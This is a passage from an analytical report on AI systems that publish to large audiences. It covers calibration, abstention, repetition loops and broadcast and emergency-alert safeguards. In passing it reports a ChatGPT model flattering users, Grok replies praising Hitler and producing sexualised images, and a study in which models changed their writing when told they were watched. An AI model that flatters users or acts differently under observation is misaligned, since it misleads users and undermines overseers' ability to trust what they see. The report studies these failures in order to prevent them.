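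These faults reached many people without any single message needing a large audience. Most Grok replies had a few dozen views at most, ChatGPT answered people one at a time, and Apple's summaries appeared on individual phones. A rule that required more certainty only for messages with many readers would have let nearly all of these messages through. The changes behind the messages reached far more people, because a new prompt, model or feature affects everyone who uses the system. For these operators, caution should scale with the number of people a change affects. Like the fixed-cost argument, this supports more checking before release, but it offers little guidance on the confidence threshold for any one message.

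Releasing a change to everyone at once caused much of the damage in May, in July and with GPT-4o. If xAI had applied the July update to 1% of replies, those replies would have drawn about 200,000 views over the same 16 hours instead of 20 million. There would still have been about 1,400 of them, enough for a person to notice the praise of Hitler. But a small release can make a faulty change look safe, as the GPT-4o test did. A trial of Grok's editing tool with a few thousand users also would not have predicted the image flood, because the tool had drawn modest use until Musk advertised it.

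Speed mattered most for the images. If X had capped the account at twice its earlier volume, Grok would have posted about 620,000 images in those nine days instead of 4.4 million. But at the proportion the New York Times reported, about 250,000 of the 620,000 would still have been sexualised images of women, so the tool would have remained unacceptable.

Community Notes are too slow to replace any of this. In *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of posts that X users asked Grok to verify, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. In that time, Grok's account would have written about 62,000 more replies in English.

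Apple had the BBC's complaint for weeks, and X let the image flood run for days after victims began to complain, so slow detection explains little of the damage in either case. In July, xAI may have needed up to 13 of the 16 hours to notice the replies, and it then took at least three to halt them. The figures that companies like to watch can make such delays worse. An alarm tied to engagement would have missed the image flood, since X's head of product announced on 6 January, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. An alarm tied to user ratings would have missed OpenAI's flattering model, which users had rated well.

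An operator can delete output afterwards only if it controls the channel. xAI could take down Grok's replies, but an agent that had emailed 5,000 customers about refunds could only email them again. Checks before sending are therefore more important for agents that send mass messages than for public accounts.

All of these cases became public because many people saw them or because the mistakes were embarrassing. Cases chosen this way would tend to involve large audiences even if audience size had no effect on how often or how badly systems fail. Companies seldom publish faults that a reviewer catches or a breaker halts after ten minutes, so we don't know whether xAI's checks stopped half of all bad updates or 99% of them. Faults at small operators also go unreported, as do some at large companies. For example, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out in July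 2025 that Grok had already used "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme, hundreds of times.

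## Experiments on holding back and on repetition

In laboratory experiments, researchers can count every question a model answers or declines to answer, which they can't do with incident records. They have studied confidence and repetition at length, but there is very little evidence on whether a model takes more care when its instructions mention a large audience.

### Calibration and abstention

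A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the stories it scores at 0.90 are true. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. A model that assigns 0.90 to every answer and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

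*Abstention* means declining to answer, which for a broadcaster means keeping a story off the air. It can work without calibration. If a model gave every true story 0.99 and every false one 0.93, its scores would be poor estimates of the probability that a story is true, but a cut-off of 0.96 would separate the stories perfectly. The operator could find that cut-off only from past results, however, and couldn't work it out by weighing losses against benefits.

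An operator can estimate a model's confidence by asking how sure it is, or by reading the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and adjusting them against past results. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares the two methods in four models. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for the adjusted scores. Stated confidence still helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the adjusted score. An operator with access to both may do best to combine them.

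The calibration error doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), earlier experiments by Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence is often too high.

### When 0.95 means 0.85

A hypothetical station airs a certain kind of story only when its model's stated confidence is at least 0.95, because a false story does 19 times as much harm as a true one does good. If the stated confidence is ten points too high, stories that score 0.95 are true 85% of the time, and stories that score 1.00 are true 90% of the time.

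If the scores of 100 aired stories are spread evenly across that range, they average 0.975, so the station expects two or three false stories but airs twelve or thirteen. If each true story does a listener 1 unit of good and each false one does 19 units of harm, the station expects a net benefit of 50 units per listener but causes a net harm of 150.

A higher threshold can't fix this for stories that need a probability of 0.95, because the station would have to require a stated confidence of 1.05. A person therefore has to check every story of this kind. The correction is easier at lower thresholds. Ordinary news that needs a probability of 0.80 can go out at a stated 0.90. The chlorine warning needed only 0.09, so it should still go out even if its score of 0.85 really means 0.75.

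Calibration therefore matters most when the threshold is high, and for messages that can set off a crowd, the threshold rises with the audience. In the earlier example, it reached 0.98 for a million listeners, which allows a 2% chance of error. The lowest calibration error in *Causal Evidence* is larger, at 0.03, though this is an average over all scores, and the error at the highest scores could be smaller or larger. A national station has little reason to trust a model's confidence alone for such messages. A village station with a threshold of 0.80 has more room for error.

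### How often current models guess

The most recent figures on abstention come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, and has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that when a model failed to give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

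In late October 2026 the rate was 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's November models guessed more often, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

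A broadcaster needs to know what share of the answers it airs will be false, which also depends on the model's accuracy. The table estimates this per 100 questions from the published accuracy, guessing rates and scores, and counts partial answers as abstentions. Artificial Analysis adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. The last column instead subtracts four points for each wrong answer, the penalty that corresponds to the threshold of 0.80.

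| Model | Right | Wrong | Errors among answers given | Published score | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 4% | 46 | 40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 7% | 54 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.3 | 21% | 48 | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 13% | 67 | 31 |

By this estimate, Claude Fable 5.2 gives an answer anyway in about 57% of the cases where it lacks the right one, more often than Opus 5.5. But it has the right answer to so many more questions that fewer of its answers are wrong. It has the best published score, but falls below both Gemini models once the penalty for an error is roughly three times the credit for a right answer. A station whose errors do more harm as its audience grows might therefore need a different model as well as a different threshold. But these figures are for the models' default behavior, and Fable might again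 score above the Gemini models if an outside program dropped its least confident answers.

A model's tendency to guess can also change abruptly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate can also vary with settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium. A station that changes its model or settings should measure its error rate again, even if its threshold stays the same.

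The benchmark tests what a model remembers, while a radio host mostly has to judge whether a post in its feed is true. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how a model would handle news.

### Choosing a cut-off from past results

An operator with badly calibrated scores can still set a cut-off from its own records. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that works with any measure of uncertainty. The method takes a set of past answers marked right or wrong and, for each possible cut-off, estimates the error rate among the answers it would have let through. It then adds a margin for sample size and picks the loosest cut-off whose error rate, including the margin, stays under the target.

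The margin can be large. If 200 past stories cleared a cut-off and four of them (2%) were false, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 5%. If six were false (3%), that upper limit rises to nearly 6%, and a station with a 5% target would have to choose a stricter cut-off or collect more stories.

It also matters which error rate a system limits. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes the error rate among published answers from the chance that a question leads to a published error. Some other methods control the second rate. If a station receives 1,000 stories and airs 100, of which 20 are false, the second rate is only 2%, but one in five of the stories listeners hear is false.

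All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* fits its confidence scores on one set of trivia questions, applies them unchanged to a second set, and notes that this comes with no comparable guarantee. A station that sets its cut-off during a quiet spring also has no such guarantee when a dam breaks, which may be when it has the most listeners.

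Evidence is mixed on whether the model itself can apply a threshold. *Causal Evidence* finds that confidence predicts abstention, but *I-CALM* (2026) cites recent evidence that models may fail to turn their stated confidence into abstention that responds to risk. Both could be true, because a model may abstain more often when it is unsure but do so at the same confidence level whether the penalty for a mistake is one unit or nineteen. This is another reason to apply the threshold outside the model.

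### Why one repetition leads to another

A confidence threshold does not stop a presenter from repeating a harmless phrase over and over. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far, including its own earlier output, to compute a probability for every possible next token. A separate rule then picks one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token.

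Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that rules favoring the most probable text produce bland writing and loops. When they had GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, it ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. They also found that, for the vast majority of phrases, each repetition made the next one more likely, even when they had picked the words at random.

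Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated sentences 100 times in the input of a model with 750 million parameters and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. One of their examples is "I love oranges". The first time, many words could follow "I love". When "I love" appears again, the model can copy the word that followed it before, so "oranges" becomes more probable. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens.

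Each new copy of a sentence gives the model another example to follow, so the sentence's probability keeps rising until it levels off. It rises fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with. A model is therefore particularly prone to repeating its own sentences, because greedy decoding chose them for being probable.

Small changes in these probabilities have a large effect on the chance of repeating a whole sentence. If each token in a 15-token sentence has a probability of 0.90, a model that samples tokens according to their probabilities will reproduce the sentence about 21% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 86%. At 0.999 it is 98.5%, and the model repeats the sentence about 66 more times on average before a different token breaks the loop.

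Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, which picks at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.95. This keeps some variety but excludes the thousands of very unlikely tokens that turn text into gibberish when any token can be picked. The method prevents loops better than it ends them, because once the next token of a repeated sentence has a probability above the chosen share, it is the only token in the set and is always picked.

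Xu and colleagues instead trained the model on passages made of one repeated sentence, with a penalty that taught it to lower the sentence's probability with each copy. The model then repeated itself much less and was no worse at predicting ordinary text.

This mechanism probably contributed to the catchphrases on Gemini's radio station, which persisted through the conversation history. But Xu and colleagues put their copies back to back, while songs and other commentary separated Gemini's, and the effect may be weaker when the copies are farther apart. If even one earlier copy makes a sentence more likely to recur, a station that replaces old scripts with a summary should avoid quoting sign-offs in the summary.

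### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but they have returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable token.

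A response counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3, a small model, looped in 30%, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it was trained on. OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

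To find out why, Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a puzzle in which the solver must pick the correct branch out of five. In the training examples, the solver moved towards the goal 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. The model learned how to go back but couldn't tell which branch was correct, so it should split the 0.70 probability of moving forward evenly, giving each branch 0.14. That makes going back, at 0.30, the most probable single step, and at temperature 0 the model kept returning to the start.

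An AI radio host may face a similar choice when its software requires commentary and it has nothing new to talk about. It can always use its usual sign-off, but it will struggle to find a fresh and relevant remark. Nobody has tested whether this explains what happened on Gemini's station.

A second version of the puzzle shows that loops can have causes other than copying. Any branch was a reasonable choice here, but the model kept favouring the same ones. Between consecutive visits, its top choice stayed the same about 80% of the time and its second choice about 60% of the time, even though it had never acted on the second choice and so had no earlier use of it to copy. The loops at temperature 0 disappeared when the training examples favoured branches that the solver had not yet tried.

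Raising the temperature reduced looping in both the puzzles and the real models, but it did not teach the model which step was right. In a version of the first puzzle that let the solver explore wrong branches, responses at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. On the radio, a higher temperature might get rid of a presenter's catchphrase and vary the wording, but still leave the presenter saying nothing of substance.

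*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, including closed commercial ones. Some repeated numbers and others whole statements, usually after getting stuck. The reasoning became circular before the wording began to repeat, and the researchers could predict loops of statements early from the model's internal activations. Repetition can also be penalised in training. *Know When to Stop* (2026) treats it as one of several signs of wasted reasoning, and compares each answer with others in its group to avoid penalising long but sound solutions.

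These experiments all concern single answers. For agents that run for weeks, the nearest evidence is still Andon's radio trial.

### What repetition detectors miss

Three kinds of detector can run outside the model, using only the scripts. The simplest counts repeated sequences of words, as Pipis and colleagues did. Their rule would catch Grok's "All Blues" loop after about two minutes, when the sentence had been repeated a little over twenty times. It would never catch "Stay in the manifest", which is too short, or a template in which the song title changes every time. Counting shorter sequences would catch more repetition but also flag more ordinary speech.

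A second detector measures the *compression ratio*, the size of a text divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Compression programs store a repeated passage once and then refer back to it, so a hundred copies of a 90-character sentence shrink from 9,000 characters to a few hundred at most. The ratio takes little computation and needs no fixed sequence length, but it can miss a phrase that recurs in otherwise varied speech. At its peak of 229 uses a day, Gemini's catchphrase came to about 4,600 characters. If the station aired 229 links a day of 600 characters each, that was only 3% of the script. Gzip also looks back only about 32,000 characters, or less than six hours of such a script, so it would not detect that today's breakfast show was a copy of yesterday's.

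The third uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing each new link with earlier ones can reveal a template, a paraphrase with few words in common, and perhaps the repeated return to the same ideas that comes before a loop. But the comparison may miss a catchphrase at the end of an otherwise new link, because the catchphrase hardly changes the link's overall meaning. It will also miss a presenter who alternates between two scripts if the program compares each link only with the one before it.

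All three can wrongly flag deliberate repetition, such as a station's name or sign-off. Xu and colleagues note that names, set phrases and proverbs recur naturally in long documents, and they object to methods that penalise every repetition. A detector should check the presenter's script but skip song lyrics, because choruses repeat by design.

Emergency notices are the most serious case. If the chlorine host reads the same 40-word warning every five minutes, the twentieth reading, after 95 minutes, breaks the rule that Pipis and colleagues used, even though new listeners still need to hear it. An embedding detector may also mistake an update for a repeat. "The wind is now carrying the gas north" and "the wind is now carrying the gas south" are nearly identical in wording and subject, so the detector may suppress the second even though it is the most important message of the night.

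To determine whether a repeated warning is a fault, a detector needs both the text and a record of whether a person or an official feed ordered the repetition, and until when.

### Telling a model how many people are listening

A search found no experiments that vary only the stated size of the audience, so there may be no direct evidence that an operator can make a system more cautious simply by adding to the prompt that a million people are listening.

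The closest experiment is by Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*. They ran 100 ten-round debates on whether AI is conscious, each among four copies of GPT-5.2. They kept the topic, model and temperature the same and changed only a notice about who was observing, with 20 debates in each of five conditions. Two of the notices warned of strict monitoring by people, and one of those two named university researchers. The other three described monitoring by an AI auditor, an audience of researchers who were not monitoring, and complete isolation.

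Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured how much word variety grew between the first and last rounds. It rose by about 24% to 25% under human monitoring, 22% under the AI auditor and 18% with the passive audience. The evidence that the conditions differ in this growth is modest (p = 0.031), but the evidence that they differ in message length is much stronger. Mentioning an audience produced longer messages, which may explain part of the difference in word variety, since length lowers the share of distinct words.

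So a sentence about who is watching can change how a model writes. But the experiment did not measure whether the debaters made fewer false claims, hedged more or declined to answer, so an AI radio host that knows about its audience might talk for longer without becoming more cautious.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated audiences of customers and voters. The models then produced different amounts of disinformation depending on whether the researchers had described the audience by life stories or by demographic facts. This result, too, concerns the kind of audience and not its size, and the models learned from the audience's reactions instead of being given an audience size in a prompt.

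A direct test would give a model the same news story twice and change only the number of listeners in the prompt, for example from ten to a million. The evidence for the stories would range from one anonymous post to several official statements, so that researchers could find how much evidence it takes for the model to broadcast. They would know which stories were true, and would record whether the model aired each one, hedged it, held it or asked a person.

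The stories should also differ in how a large audience ought to affect the evidence the model requires. For a football score, audience size should make no difference. With a million listeners, the model should require more evidence before reporting a rumour that a bank is failing, and less before reporting a flood warning that neighbours will pass on. A model that held back more on all three would be wrong about the football score and dangerously wrong about the flood, even though it would look careful.

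Both prompts should mention the same observer, since Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that mentioning one affects the writing. Some of the small-audience prompts should contain a large irrelevant number, such as a licence number, in case any large number has an effect. The test is affordable, since about 470 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in how often the model broadcasts, assuming the two versions led to different decisions on 15% of stories. Researchers would need that many pairs for each kind of story, and would have to repeat the test with several models and wordings.

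## Lessons from broadcasting and public warnings

An operator could still place safeguards outside the model, whatever such a test found. Radio stations have used safeguards beyond the presenter's own judgment for decades, because presenters can't take back what they say live.

### The delay and the dump button

Many stations that put guests or callers on air delay live speech by a few seconds so that the presenter or other staff can press a *dump button*, which deletes sound that listeners have not yet heard. According to matthew.media (2023), the delay unit usually sits in an equipment room, between the studio and the transmitter.

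*How does radio and TV delay work?*, a discussion on a web forum, explains how a broadcast delay unit works. At first the unit passes sound straight through. It then plays the sound slightly more slowly than it arrives, which listeners don't notice, and stores the difference until it holds perhaps 15 seconds. If a caller swears, the presenter presses a button, and the unit drops the stored sound and jumps ahead to the live sound from the studio. Listeners hear a skip in the conversation, whereas older tape systems left several seconds of silence.

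Pressing the button also uses up the delay. A unit that plays 3% slow needs almost four minutes to rebuild seven seconds, and a caller who swears again in that time may be heard on air. A longer delay reduces this problem. Radio World describes a unit that holds up to 40 seconds and can delete as little as one, so a station that deletes eight seconds still has 32 left.

Radio World explains that the traditional delay is about seven seconds because that gives the presenter enough time to react and press the button. This is long enough to catch words that are plainly unfit for air, such as an obscenity, but far too short to find out whether a chemical works is leaking chlorine, so the button hardly protects listeners from plausible falsehoods.

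A broadcast delay also protects only the outputs that pass through it. The London talk station LBC, for example, once fed its FM service from the wrong side of the delay, which left that service unprotected.

### Silence, stuck playout and grave news

Stations also use detectors that don't interpret the programme's content. A silence detector, for example, measures the loudness of the output. If the level stays too low for a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, the detector alerts an engineer and can switch to a backup player with its own store of music. A long pause in a radio play can set it off by mistake.

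Grok's "All Blues" loop would have passed this test because the station was never silent. A detector for stuck playout has to compare the current sound with what aired a few minutes earlier, or check that the playout software has moved on to the next item. Neither detector would detect a presenter who stops talking while the songs keep changing, as Grok 4.3 nearly did.

News editors commonly ask for more confirmation for graver stories. They may report a road closure on one official's word, but want two independent sources before accusing someone of fraud. Two reports that rest on the same social media post count as one source. This practice agrees with the earlier arithmetic, provided that "graver" means more harmful if false. By that measure the chlorine warning needs less confirmation, so an editor who held it for a second source because it sounded serious would be misapplying the rule.

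### Hawaii's missile alert

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) reports the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator. At 8:05 a.m. a supervisor began a drill by phoning the warning officers, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and playing a recording. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill".

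Three officers heard the call. One, who later reported hearing only that sentence, chose the template for a live missile alert from a menu. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for tests, and the officer clicked "yes" at 8:07. The alert went to phones, televisions and radios. Senator Brian Schatz, quoted in Maui Now's *FCC: No Reasonable Safeguards to Prevent False Missile Alert in Hawai‘i*, said it affected more than a million and a half people.

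The agency had its first sign of the mistake within a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded. At 8:12 it cancelled the alert, which stopped further transmission but did not remove the message from phones or tell anyone they were safe. The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, passed it on four minutes later.

Staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems themselves. They called the federal emergency agency to check which type of message to use, and agreed on that in 45 seconds. An official began writing the correction at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the original alert.

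Detection took one of those minutes. Another 19 passed before the meeting, and writing and sending the message took 14. The agency had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction template and no procedure for using one. With 1.5 million people affected, each extra minute meant up to 25,000 more person-hours of fear. Writing a template takes the same effort for a village as for a state, so preparing corrections, like checking messages, is more worthwhile when the audience is larger. Ontario took even longer than Hawaii to correct its false nuclear alert in 2020, at 108 minutes, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

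Hawaii's agency then wrote a correction template and began requiring two credentialed officers for every alert and test. It also asked its software supplier to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since nobody else on duty believed the missile was real. The "are you sure" prompt was shown only to the officer who already believed it was real.

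She also said the FCC would recommend more than one approver for "high-impact alerts that affect a significant percentage of the population". This is official support for scaling caution to audience size by reducing the autonomy level. The recommendation does not require officers to be more certain about a missile when more people are at risk.

### Los Angeles County's evacuation warning

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County issued an evacuation warning for the Kenneth Fire. The warning was meant for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills, but it went to nearly 10 million county residents and some people in neighbouring counties, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

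The fault was in software from Genasys. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Rep. Robert Garcia, 2025) explains that the software failed to upload the outline of the target area to the federal alert system and did not warn the county that the outline was missing. Genasys blamed a network disruption. The alert's wording was also vague about location, which left people far from the fire unsure whether it applied to them.

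The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. But some phones kept receiving old alerts over the following days, when the federal system had no active ones. LAist reported a second false alarm at 4:24 a.m., with no correction. ABC News obtained emails in which an official wrote that "so far all efforts have been unsuccessful" (*Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*).

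In an April letter, Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that phone towers were releasing stored messages as their power returned. Garcia rejected this in a May report, blaming overloaded networks, alerts that stayed active for too long, and messages without the unique identifiers that would help phones detect messages they had already shown.

The software now warns users when an alert is about to go to the whole county, and the county's templates include the date and time. The state sent the county's alerts until 30 January while Genasys added and tested the safeguards.

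Hawaii's remedy, approval by a second officer, would probably have failed here. The county knows of no sign of trouble on the screen, so the second officer would have seen a correctly targeted warning and approved it. A check that compares the audience a message is about to reach with the audience the sender chose could have caught the fault. If the target area is missing, the software should ask for it instead of alerting everyone.

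Stopping quickly did not help much either. McGinnis testified that phone companies and most broadcasters in Hawaii relayed the alert within seconds. A push alert can reach nearly its whole audience before anyone can stop it, so the operator is left with checking it beforehand and correcting it afterwards.

### The late order in west Altadena

Two nights before that false alert, Los Angeles County had the opposite problem, a late warning. The Eaton Fire broke out on the evening of 7 January, and the county sent the first evacuation orders at 7:26 p.m. That evening's orders and warnings covered only areas east of Lake Avenue, which runs through Altadena. The county didn't order west Altadena to evacuate until 3:25 a.m. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths were west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist.

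Los Angeles County has published the timeline from a review by McChrystal Group, a consultancy it hired. The first confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue was at 12:55 a.m. At 2:18, a crew reported by radio that the fire front seemed to be moving west. Commanders asked for evacuation messages at about 3:00, and emergency staff sent them 25 minutes later, 67 minutes after the radio report. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) reports that the review found the process slow and convoluted, that it involved several leaders, and that only four staff had training in the alert software.

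In Hawaii, one officer took two minutes to go from a telephone call to a statewide alert. That speed was harmful because the call was part of a drill, but an alert sent that quickly could have helped people in west Altadena.

The reviews differ on blame. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the county commissioned at its fire department's request, found "no failure" to order the evacuation sooner. High winds had grounded all aircraft, so commanders could not see where the fire was going. The main front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m. Citygate also questioned an account that field staff had urged a wider evacuation before midnight. McChrystal Group acknowledged in an amendment to its *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) that the text messages from that time named only two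 zones and did not mention Altadena.

State investigators were more critical. MyNewsLA's *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026) says a report commissioned by the governor confirmed failures to plan, communicate and respond. MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) says that in December the State Auditor cited delayed evacuation alerts.

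Citygate makes a fair case that commanders did not ignore clear evidence, but a warning should not always wait for clear evidence. Suppose a needless warning does a household 1 unit of harm and a timely one does 50 units of good. A warning is then justified once the chance that the household is in danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, and a fire spreading unseen in high winds could easily pass that threshold. The county could also issue an evacuation warning, which, unlike an order, is not mandatory. Citygate notes that commanders sometimes warned the zones next to an evacuated one, though this was not policy. Warning too many people can block the roads for those already fleeing, so the threshold should be somewhat higher than 2%, but hardly high enough to require a sighting of the fire front.

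The delay in Altadena seems to have come from missing or slowly relayed information more than from fear of a false alarm. Officials elsewhere admit to that fear. Steven Kuhr, a former emergency director for New York state, told ProPublica that there is "a certain reluctance to send emergency messages out", and some of his counterparts lost their jobs over warnings of disasters that did not materialize. Kerr County sent no alerts through the federal system during the Texas floods of July 2025, but fear may not be the reason, since ProPublica also describes small offices with too much to do.

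### How a second approval delays a true warning

Suppose a warning officer wrongly approves 1% of false alerts, such as one triggered by a drill, and wrongly holds back 5% of true ones, such as a warning of an attack. If two officers must both approve an alert and their mistakes are independent, only one false alert in 10,000 gets through. But either officer can block a true alert, so the share held back rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

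The second approval also takes time. Two minutes uses up 3% of an hour's notice and 20% of ten minutes' notice. Earthquake alerts offer only seconds, which rules out approval by a person. The American system, ShakeAlert, is therefore automatic, and it sent a false alert in December 2025. Members of Congress asked why several seismic stations had reported false shaking, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). Software can require several stations to agree before it sends an alert, which adds hardly any delay, but this fails if they all make the same mistake. Requiring several language models to agree fails in the same way if they share errors.

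An emergency agency that requires a second officer to approve each alert can limit the delay with a timeout, so that one officer may send the alert if nobody else answers within a minute. The timeout removes the protection of a second check when no one else is there. In Hawaii it would have removed almost none of that protection, because two people who knew it was a drill were on duty in the same watch centre.

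### Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) calls the loss of credibility after false alarms "warning fatigue". Research on the size of this effect is mixed. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But when the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996, they found that earlier false alarms had little influence on decisions to evacuate.

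The two results are compatible. Tornado warnings are frequent and leave minutes to act, while people facing a hurricane have days to watch the forecast and decide for themselves. An AI host that interrupts the music every week with an unconfirmed emergency is closer to the tornado case. Neither study tests the effect of one spectacular error. Los Angeles might have provided some evidence, but KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports that McChrystal Group's review of the county's alerts left out the Kenneth Fire message because it concerned a different fire.

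DPMC lists three ways to reduce warning fatigue: raise the trigger level, be open about uncertainty, and explain why a false alarm happened. Only the first means missing more real emergencies, so an operator should start with the other two.

True messages can also do harm once they are out of date. McChrystal Group found that the phrase "The fire is moving east", which spread on social media during the Eaton Fire, made some people west of Lake Avenue complacent. The fire did move east at first. An AI station that repeats such a report all night needs to say when the report was made and set a time for it to expire.

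### Applying these lessons to an AI broadcaster

When an AI host writes its script before another program voices it, a checker can read the whole item before any of it airs, which isn't possible with a human presenter speaking live. The station can hold a joke for ten minutes but air a warning immediately. It still needs the traditional broadcast delay for callers and for models that produce speech directly.

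The dump button needs some changes when the presenter is a model. A human presenter who swears on air usually notices and stops, but a model in a faulty state may repeat the error before the delay has rebuilt. The station should therefore play music until the full delay is restored. It should also delete the offending words from the conversation history so that the model does not copy them, and it could leave a short note in their place that the audience never heard them.

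A producer with a dump button can follow one presenter, who speaks one sentence at a time. In autumn 2025 Grok wrote about 16 English replies every seven seconds, all in different conversations, which is too many for a producer to follow. For output like that, a program has to replace the dump button and screen every message, with people checking a sample.

Two-person approval works for an AI broadcaster only if the second check is independent. A second copy of the model, given the same feed, resembles the Hawaiian officer clicking "yes" to confirm his own alert. A person who can phone the fire service to check the report is a much better second approver. Preparing a correction in advance works for an AI broadcaster without this difficulty. The correction should go out through every channel that carried the error, without waiting for the model to write a new message.

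Official alerts need a different rule. An AI host should relay them word for word, without judging whether they are plausible. American broadcasters set their equipment to forward these alerts automatically, and McGinnis treated the stations in Hawaii that had not done so as a problem to fix. The host will sometimes repeat a false alert, so it must relay the official correction just as fast.

Broadcasting's way of holding people responsible is harder to apply to AI. After the Hawaii alert, the officer who sent it lost their job, two officials resigned and the agency suspended another, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. A model has no job or reputation to lose, so the threat of dismissal can't make it careful. A station therefore has to name a person who is responsible for what it broadcasts. But the threat of dismissal also makes officials hesitate to issue true warnings. A model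 might issue them more readily if its threshold depended only on the likely harm to listeners, unless the person responsible for the model set that threshold to protect their own career.

The FCC has also required broadcasters to report a false emergency alert within 24 hours of learning they sent one, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. A similar duty for AI broadcasters would reveal some of the small faults that companies now keep to themselves.

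## Lessons from algorithmic trading

When output comes too fast for a producer to follow, a program has to check it, and stock markets have dealt with this for longer than broadcasters have. Trading software can send thousands of orders a second, and regulators in the United States and the European Union require firms to limit it automatically. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lacked adequate limits in 2012 even though a rule already required them.

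### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and the trading firm Knight Capital had written code to take part. The code was for Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

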